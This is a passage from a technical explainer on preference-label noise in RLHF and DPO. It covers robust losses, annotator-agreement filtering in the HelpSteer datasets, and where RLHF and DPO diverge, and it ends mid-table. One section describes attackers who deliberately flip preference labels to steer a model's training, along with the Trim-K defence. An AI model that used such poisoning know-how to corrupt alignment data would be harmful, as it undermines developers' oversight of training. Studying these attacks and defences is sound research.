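Reward models can also be personalised to individual users, but most users provide too few labels to train a separate model for each. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe methods that learn a few components from all users, then estimate each user's weights on those components from a handful of comparisons. They also warn that a model tailored to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

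## Errors in preference labels

A labeller who would prefer response A on careful reflection may still mark response B because they misread the prompt, hurried or clicked the wrong button. The harm from this label noise depends partly on how common the errors are, but more on whether they favour one kind of response.

### Which errors Bradley-Terry allows for

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for inconsistent labels on close pairs. If two responses differ in score by 0.2, it predicts that 45% of labels will favour the lower-scoring one. A reward model fitted to enough of these labels recovers the 0.2 gap, so this inconsistency needs no correction.

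Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish uncertainty from mislabelling. In their uncertain datasets, the better response is preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true score gap. Setting $\omega=1$ gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a larger $\omega$ moves the probability closer to 1/2. The fitted gaps are then the true gaps divided by $\omega$, which preserves the ranking of responses and has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $\omega$. In their mislabelled datasets, every label has the same chance of being flipped, however large the true gap is.

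The Bradley-Terry model does not account for people clicking the wrong button on easy pairs. Under the model, only 1.8% of labels favour the worse response when the score gap is 4, but misclicks happen on those pairs too. The model also omits labellers' bias towards the longer response or the one they read last, pairs whose content makes them hard to judge, and attackers who reverse labels on purpose.

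### Random flips

Suppose people truly prefer A to B 80% of the time, but a random 10% of labels record the opposite of what the labeller meant. A then wins

$$0.9\times0.80+0.1\times0.20=0.74$$

of the recorded comparisons. The fitted score gap falls from $\log(0.80/0.20)=1.386$ to $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.046$. In general, if the true rate is $p$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the recorded rate $q$ satisfies

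$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p),\qquad q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flipped labels pull every preference rate towards 50%, but no rate crosses 50% while the flip probability $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so the response that people prefer keeps the higher score.

Flipped labels shrink large gaps the most. With 10% flips, a gap of 1 becomes 0.78, a gap of 2 becomes 1.42 and a gap of 4 becomes 2.05. No fitted gap can exceed $\log 9=2.20$, because at least 10% of labels always favour the worse response. The labels also no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the electrical-repair example, the helpfulness gap between A and B (2) was the sum of the gaps between A and C (1) and between C and B (1). After 10% flips, the two smaller gaps add up to 1.55, but direct comparisons of A and B imply a gap of 1.42, so no set of scores can match all three comparisons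 exactly.

With unlimited data, the effect of label errors resembles a somewhat stronger KL penalty. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta=1$, the trained model answers A 74% of the time instead of the 80% it would reach with correct labels. At $\beta=0.1$ it answers A more than 99.99% of the time with or without the errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the KL-penalised optimum has a higher average true score than the reference model, whatever the sizes of the gaps between rewards. It may still fall short of the best model. The sizes of the gaps matter more when a developer adds up scores for several criteria, because unequal noise then changes how much each criterion counts.

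### Errors that favour one kind of response

Suppose 60% of people truly prefer a short response to a long one, but labellers are biased towards length, so a quarter of the judgements that should favour the short response go to the long one. There are no errors in the other direction. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, but the short response now wins only $0.6\times0.75=45\%$ of comparisons, and the fitted gap changes sign, from 0.405 to −0.201. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, the short response would still have won 57% of comparisons, with a gap of 0.282.

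Position bias is easier to handle because the developer chooses the order on the screen. Suppose labellers pick the second response without thinking 10% of the time. If the better response always comes first, a true preference rate of 55% drops to 49.5%, and the recorded preference reverses. If the order is random, those choices are split evenly between the two responses, and the recorded rate is 54.5%, the same as under 5% random flips. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which errors that depend on position act like uniform flips at their average rate. Random ordering doesn't help with another of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, because that error doesn't depend on position.

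### What agreement figures measure

Developers often collect several labels for each item and discard outliers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company Nvidia did this with about 1,000 annotators, who rated responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria. At least three people rated each response, and two more did so if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. This measure counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference.

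| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. Nvidia and its contractor also kept only the three ratings that agreed best and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2. The filtering removed about half of the annotations in total, leaving 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

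The low figure for coherence doesn't necessarily mean careless ratings. If annotators use the scale in similar ways, weighted kappa is roughly

$$\kappa\approx1-\frac{\text{mean squared difference between two annotators}}{2\times\text{variance of the ratings}}.$$

Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. The standard deviation was 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness. A small variance makes kappa low even when annotators give similar scores. Judging by these spreads, two annotators' scores typically differed by no more points on coherence than on helpfulness.

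The same annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt, marking one as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a raw kappa of 0.489 for these comparisons. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those labels were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. Before this last step, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The difference could be due to position bias, or stronger models might have written more of the second responses.

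Keeping only the labels that agree most will raise measured agreement, whatever caused the disagreement. If five labellers choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three of them must match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement even though the labels are random. The effect is weaker on Nvidia's six-option scale, but the raw figure of 0.489 is still the better guide to how much the labellers agreed.

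The same selection can hide disagreement. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the three most similar of five labels will always be unanimous, and for 32% of such pairs they will favour B. The HelpSteer2 researchers acknowledge that ratings can differ because of individual preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same filters to a newer dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons and reached a kappa of 0.890. It attributes the large disagreements it removed to tasks that were too subjective or to annotators missing something important. A filter based on the distance between labels therefore removes differences of opinion as well as errors.

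Clearer guidelines, by contrast, can remove real confusion about what the question means. But the rise in helpfulness agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 combines the effects of clearer guidelines and selection.

Nvidia's filtered dataset, HelpSteer2, produced good reward models. One built on the language model Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the designated better response in each pair. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data. However, HelpSteer2 also contains responses from stronger models, so the gain may not come from cleaner labels. RewardBench also doesn't measure how well a reward model represents minority preferences, because it designates only one response in each pair as better.

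### The robust DPO loss

Instead of discarding labels, a developer can change the loss to allow for flips. Write $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for the DPO loss when the marked winner's implicit reward is ahead by $\Delta$. Reversing the label changes the loss to $\ell(-\Delta)$. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a new loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. This has to hold whichever response is really better:

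$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-\Delta)=\ell(\Delta),$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(\Delta)=\ell(-\Delta).$$

Multiply the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat\ell(-\Delta)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$, so

$$\hat\ell(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

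We can check that this is unbiased using $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ordinary loss is 0.313 on the correct label and 1.313 on the reversed one. The robust loss is 0.188 on the correct label and 1.438 on the reversed one. Since 90% of labels are correct, the robust loss averages $0.9\times0.188+0.1\times1.438=0.313$, which matches the ordinary loss on the correct label. The same formula works for training a reward model.

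An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the second term that robust DPO subtracts. Its loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\ell(-\Delta)$, and researchers call the resulting method conservative DPO. When A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, robust DPO fits the correct rate of $(0.74-0.1)/0.8=0.80$. Label smoothing fits $0.9\times0.74+0.1\times0.26=0.692$, as if someone had flipped another 10% of the labels. This shrinks the gap to 0.810, further from the true 1.386. However, label smoothing stops the gap from growing without limit when a pair has only one label. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap settles at 2.20, while robust DPO keeps widening it, faster than ordinary DPO does.

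The difference comes from how the methods weight each label. Ordinary DPO weights a label by the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the response marked as worse would be preferred. Label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight, while robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 when 10% of labels are flipped and 2 when 40% are. Robust DPO therefore gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels outnumbering them. This makes training noisier. For a simple class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

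In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. A separate sentiment model supplied the true scores. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched the score of DPO trained on clean data. The average was 0.78 for RLHF, 0.87 for RLHF with label smoothing and 0.94 for robust RLHF. The robust method assumes that labels are flipped uniformly at random, as they were here.

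### When the flip rate is unknown

Robust DPO needs the right value of $\varepsilon$. The table shows what Robust DPO would fit with unlimited data when A wins 74% of recorded comparisons.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.046 |
| 0.05 | 0.767 | 1.190 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.197 |
| 0.26 or more | Certain | No finite value |

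A true rate of 74% with no flips cannot be distinguished from a true rate of 80% with 10% flips using only anonymous labels on this pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on data held back from training.

The correction can also make biased errors worse. In the length example, 60% of people preferred the short response, but it won only 45% of comparisons because 15% of labels were wrong. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon=0.15$ would fit $(0.45-0.15)/0.7=0.429$, which is further from 0.60 than the uncorrected 0.45.

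Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, argue that an upper limit on the flip rate is enough. Their loss, called UDPO, is the same up to a constant as

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the predicted probability of the recorded label, flips included. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and set it aside, because its average differs from the clean loss. With unlimited data and the right $\varepsilon$, though, its minimum is in the same place. Its main practical difference is how it handles labels that contradict the model, as the weights for $\varepsilon=0.1$ show:

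| Gap in favour of the marked winner | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 |

UDPO largely ignores a label that the model finds very implausible. This helps if the label is wrong, but hurts if the model is.

The argument about upper limits makes the strong assumption that each pair has a correct answer that every careful person would choose. Under that assumption, the right gap is unlimited and overestimating $\varepsilon$ does no harm. But if people truly prefer A only 80% of the time, overestimating $\varepsilon$ exaggerates the preference. If preferences are firmly split 60/40 and the labels contain no errors, assuming a flip rate of 0.4 would turn the majority's preference into a certainty. A high upper limit therefore removes close calls and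 minority preferences along with the mistakes.

The researchers tested the losses on small language models by flipping extra labels at random. They also tested Dr.DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Dr.DPO uses distributionally robust optimisation, a technique for training models to cope when the data differ somewhat from the recorded sample. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama-3.2-3B model's responses to the reference model's.

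| Method | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 20% | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Label smoothing | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

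Ordinary DPO lost about 16 points on both tasks, although random flips preserve the order when data are unlimited. Label smoothing barely helped. The other three methods did much better, with comparatively small differences between them. They also beat DPO with no added flips, perhaps because the original labels contain errors or because their weights suit these tasks for some other reason.

Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating the flip rate altogether. They use losses for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is a constant $K$, such as $\ell(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$. The average loss under random flips is then

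$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K,$$

which has its minimum in the same place for every $\varepsilon$ below one half. The price is that the gap no longer measures how strongly people prefer a response. With $\ell(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$, a 51% majority and a 99% majority both push the gap up without limit, much as if the developer had replaced every label with the majority's choice.

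### Errors that depend on the content

Labellers presumably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same form of loss as UDPO but replaces $\varepsilon$ with

$$\varepsilon_x=\sigma(\omega\cdot h(x)+\omega_0),$$

where $h(x)$ is a list of features of the pair and training sets the weights $\omega$ and $\omega_0$. The features are the responses' average length and difference in length, how probable the language model finds them, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. If $\varepsilon_x$ reaches 0.5, the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 the method treats the label as reversed.

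The features FA-DPO uses stay the same if the two responses swap places. It can therefore learn that labellers often misjudge pairs with very different lengths, but it cannot directly represent errors that favour the longer response.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues set up a random flip model of the same logistic form and reversed the labels whose flip probability under that model was at least 0.8. They adjusted the model to control the total share of flipped labels. One dataset was UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4. With 40% of its labels flipped, the small language model Pythia-1B ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly after DPO, 47.7% after robust DPO and 70.8% after FA-DPO. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.0%, 64.0% and 78.9%. With 10% to 30% flipped, Pythia-1B was 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate after robust DPO than after DPO, but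 FA-DPO still gave higher accuracy than both.

This was a favourable test for FA-DPO, because the simulated errors came from the same kind of formula that it fits. The method is also circular, since it needs a good language model to spot the flips and accurate flip estimates to train the language model. The proof that the flip model converges assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences correctly. In practice, the researchers train the flip model for a while before alternating between the two models. On another dataset with 20% flips, this raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

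*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests systematic label errors by flipping labels in Anthropic's data according to length, which creates a bias towards shorter responses. Once 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose reward gap is fragile, and its accuracy declined more gradually.

### Deliberate corruption

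An attacker can choose the labels whose reversal does the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who may flip at most $K$ labels and a developer who knows $K$ but not which labels changed. They analyse log-linear models, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. If $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $z_i$ is the gap in their implicit rewards, the gradient for the correct label is $\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$. For the flipped label it is $\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$. The difference is

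$$\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i-\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i=\beta v_i.$$

Flipping a preference label changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, and the size of the change is the same whichever label is correct. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much each flip could change the gradient. The Trim-K defence removes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential effect, without trying to guess which labels are false. If $\delta$ is the largest effect among the remaining pairs and $N$ is the original number of pairs, any surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most $K\delta/(N-K)$. Removing correctly labelled pairs introduces a further error, which has its own bound. A softer version keeps the riskiest pairs but gives them less weight.

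In the main experiment, the attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. When the flips hit the pairs with the largest potential effect, the KL divergence from a model trained on clean data was 0.155 for DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.064 for the softer version. But Trim-K removes exactly the pairs that this attack flips, so the 0.018 mostly measures the effect of training on 30% less data. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target, the best defence also penalised movement away from the reference parameters. Its divergence was 0.118, compared with 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty.

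The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, and setting $K$ too high discards good data. For smaller attacks, the defence can do more harm than the attack itself. The proofs cover only log-linear models, although preliminary experiments also included small nonlinear ones.

### How much noise trained models tolerate

Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy. These estimates depend on a standard for the correct label, so close calls and disagreement can inflate them. Im and Li's own theory covers early training with DPO and several related methods. It shows that when the preferred and rejected kinds of response are easy to tell apart and there are enough comparisons, a model still ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even if a substantial share of the training labels are flipped. The share it can tolerate approaches 50% as the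 dataset grows. When the two kinds of response overlap, the model needs many more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

Reward models appear fairly tolerant of random errors in preference labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of the labels with random ones and still measured 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, close to the result without added noise. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 53.2%, about what guessing would give. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so randomising 25% of the labels does about as much harm as flipping 12.5% of them.

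Label errors can make a model's responses much worse while only slightly reducing its ability to rank responses. Xu and colleagues also trained Pythia-1B with DPO on a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred and rejected responses differ sharply. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the model's accuracy at ranking clean pairs from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate against the reference model fell from 87.0% to 34.1%.

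## Where RLHF and DPO give different results

RLHF and DPO share an optimum only under ideal conditions. Which of those conditions fails in practice affects which method does better.

### Responses that always win

Most preference pairs have a single label, so one response wins every recorded comparison. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if every label favours A over C, no finite gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses minimises the DPO loss, so training drives the probability of C towards zero. A stronger KL penalty doesn't help, because their log-ratio is the gap divided by $\beta$, and an infinite gap stays infinite for any finite $\beta$.

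This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and the developer collects three labels, all three will favour A 51% of the time.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three possible responses with one label for each pair. The response that won both its comparisons got a probability of almost 1 at every penalty strength they tried. They also argue that DPO drives the probability of any response that never wins towards zero. They expect this to be more common in real data, because a rarely sampled response may never get the chance to win.

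Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the score with the response's average win rate, or Borda count:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\text{Borda}(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A Borda count lies between 0 and 1, so no response can outscore another by more than 1 and the penalty keeps its force. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Like DPO, it can learn directly from preference pairs, with the loss

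$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Multiplying the target by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward gap of 1/2 for each label. If there are only two responses and a share $p$ of the labels favours A, a gap of $p-1/2$ minimises the squared error. For $p=0.8$ the gap is 0.3, compared with 1.386 under DPO. If A always beats C and the reference model gives both equally often, a model trained to the IPO optimum answers A 62.2% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$. At the DPO optimum, the model answers A every time for both values of $\beta$.

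IPO's drawback is that it treats all pairs with a single preference label alike, whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target because it exaggerates small differences and shrinks large ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1/2 corresponds to a 62% probability that the higher-reward response is preferred.

In theory, a separate reward model has the same problem as DPO because it minimises the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that it usually avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise it, which stops it from fitting infinite gaps. The KL penalty then acts on finite scores. If the fitted gap between A and C is 3, RLHF answers A 95.3% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 57.4% at $\beta=10$. Stopping DPO early can also limit the problem, but the result then depends on the length of training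 as well as $\beta$. Azar and colleagues' experiments used only three or four possible responses and no language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how much harm it does at scale.

### Learning from few comparisons

RLHF may also need fewer comparisons than DPO to learn the scores. Shi and colleagues trace this to the way a language model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A model trained with DPO must also learn how promising each partial response is. If a response consists of token $a$ followed by token $b$, the optimum multiplies the reference probability of $a$ by $e^{q(a)/\beta}$, up to normalisation, where

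$$q(a)=\beta\log\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{r(a,b)/\beta}.$$

The score $r$ may depend on only a few features of the response, but $q(a)$ also depends on how the reference model tends to continue after $a$, so $q(a)$ lacks the simple pattern found in the scores.

Shi and colleagues prove a gap between RLHF's reward model and DPO for a two-token task in which only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the score directly. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's mean squared error on score gaps can fall to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least about $d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, these bounds are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

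Achieving the smaller error requires restricting the reward model to $k$ features and finding the right ones, which is computationally hard when $d$ is large. A faster method guarantees only an error of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error holds once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more, and at that size the faster method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. So the proof doesn't establish an advantage over DPO for RLHF with the faster method, which is the version a developer could easily run.

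The researchers also tested the two on GPT-2 Large, a small language model, using 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. The reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank. They cite similar results from another group on larger Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

### Responses missing from the data

Neither RLHF nor DPO learns directly about responses that nobody compared. RLHF has an extra safeguard because it applies the KL penalty to the responses the model currently produces.

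Suppose the reference model gives A and B almost half the time each and a nonsensical response D once in a million, and no comparison includes D. With a helpfulness gap of 2 and $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is 7.39 times as likely as B. A model that answers A 88.1% of the time and B 11.9% satisfies this, and so does one that answers A 8.8% of the time, B 1.2% and D 90%. The two models have the same DPO loss, although their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.33 and 12.1. In RLHF, the second model would keep producing D during training and receive a KL penalty of 13.7 each time.

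Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those a trained model might give. They assume that the comparisons come from the reference model's responses. Global coverage then requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every response and every model the training could return. If the implicit rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best KL-penalised objective by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. Without global coverage, some models meet the same accuracy condition but have an infinite KL divergence. The researchers prove a similar result for IPO.

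RLHF needs the ratio to be bounded only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This works because its reward model gives bounded scores. If the scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained model can gain at most $2R$ in average score over the reference model. It must also do at least as well on the penalised objective, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le2R.$$

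The protection depends on $\beta$. With scores between −5 and 5, even a badly mistaken reward model can multiply D's odds against any other response by at most $e^{10/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, this can raise D's probability from one in a million to about 2%. At $\beta=0.1$, the limit is $e^{100}$, which is too large to give any practical protection.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the existence of such bad models doesn't show that DPO would return one. But DPO can shift probability to responses outside the data, and sometimes this helps. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features $(1,0)$, $(½,½)$ and $(0,1)$, which a simple model initially gives equally often. Suppose the data compare only the second and third, and the second has a reward higher by 1. At $\beta=1$, DPO extends this trend to the first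 response, and the three probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, which is right if the first response is the best but harmful if the trend doesn't continue.

Song and colleagues also propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the model's own fresh responses, without needing labels or a reward model for them. On Reddit summaries, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 and from 69.0 to 49.0, respectively. PPO achieved higher win rates in earlier work on the same task, so controlling the divergence closed only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

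### Models that cannot represent the truth

With unlimited data, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which model is too limited, the reward model or the policy. Shi and colleagues compare the methods on the KL-penalised objective, calculated with the true scores. They assume exact optimisation and response pairs drawn from the reference model.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
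|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the language model is limited, RLHF learns the true scores and then finds the best language model that the limit allows. DPO looks for the language model whose implicit rewards best predict people's choices, which may be a different model. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF loses information while fitting it, a stage that DPO skips. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well.

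Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes a model worse even with unlimited correct labels. The reference model produces each of three responses a third of the time. The language model being trained has a single adjustable parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$ for the middling response, $e^{-\theta}$ for the best and 1 for the worst. Making the middling response more likely therefore always makes the best one less likely.

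If nearly all the comparisons are between the middling and worst responses, DPO sets $\theta$ to match the gap between their scores, which makes the best response less likely. The table shows the result for scores of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta=4$.

| Training | Middling | Best | Worst | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middling against worst | 0.419 | 0.254 | 0.327 | 0.93 |
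| DPO, equal numbers for every pair | 0.299 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 1.04 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 0.287 | 0.382 | 0.331 | 1.05 |

In general, DPO minimises the mismatch between true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The weights affect the result only when the model is too limited to match every pair, because they then determine which pairs it fits more closely. RLHF depends much less on these weights, provided its reward model has learned the true scores. The failure in this example requires both a very restricted model and a lopsided dataset, since DPO would move the model in the right direction if each pair were compared equally often. Real language models have billions of parameters, and we can't infer from the example how often they face such a stark conflict.

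The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the score of each response in the dataset. It penalises corrections that would change RLHF's optimum when $\beta$ is large. In the example, adding 1.5 to the implicit rewards of both the middling and the best response lets $\theta=-0.125$ match all three score gaps exactly. The model then reaches an average score of 1.04 whichever pairs dominate the data.

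Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, with accuracies of 46.6% and 52.0%. The experiments didn't include RLHF, so they show that the corrections help but not that AuxDPO matches RLHF.

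Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model's scores as the true scores. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which trains on newly generated pairs. RLHF did better when they froze half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true scores, while online DPO did better when they limited the reward model but not the language model. They also point to larger published studies that fit this pattern, including one in which DPO beat PPO when PPO used a weak reward model.

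Shi and colleagues expect the language model to limit performance more often than the reward model when the two are of similar size, because the language model must also learn the value of partial responses. That would help explain why a small reward model can be good enough. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to score responses from a language model with 175 billion.

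### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it learns from preference pairs collected before training. As the model learns, its responses gradually become less like those in the pairs. Online DPO generates new pairs from the current model, has a person or a reward model label them, and trains on the labelled pairs.

Fresh pairs can help even when the reward model and language model share the same limitations. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO, because it fits the scores most closely on the responses the model now gives. RLHF also uses fresh responses, but its reward model is usually still trained on the old comparisons. Fresh pairs make no difference in another of their constructions, where only the language model is limited. Online and offline DPO produce the same model in that case, and it is worse than RLHF's.

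The difference between RLHF and DPO also depends on how the developer samples the pairs. Online DPO's updates approximate those for the KL-penalised objective when the pairs come from a particular mixture of responses, some closer to the reference model and some further from it. The approximation gets worse when scores are large or the implicit rewards fit them poorly. In the GPT-2 experiments, RLHF's advantage grew as the multiplier on the true scores rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4.

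Other methods choose new responses to fill gaps in the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes one, XPO, which is a version of DPO that explores optimistically. How much data it needs depends on the best coverage any sampling strategy could provide, so it is less of a problem if the reference model rarely gives good responses.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

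In October 2024, Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference data to compare DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. All three started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. REINFORCE generated four responses to each prompt and compared each response's score with the average of the other three. PPO used a second trained network to estimate the expected score.

| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
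|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
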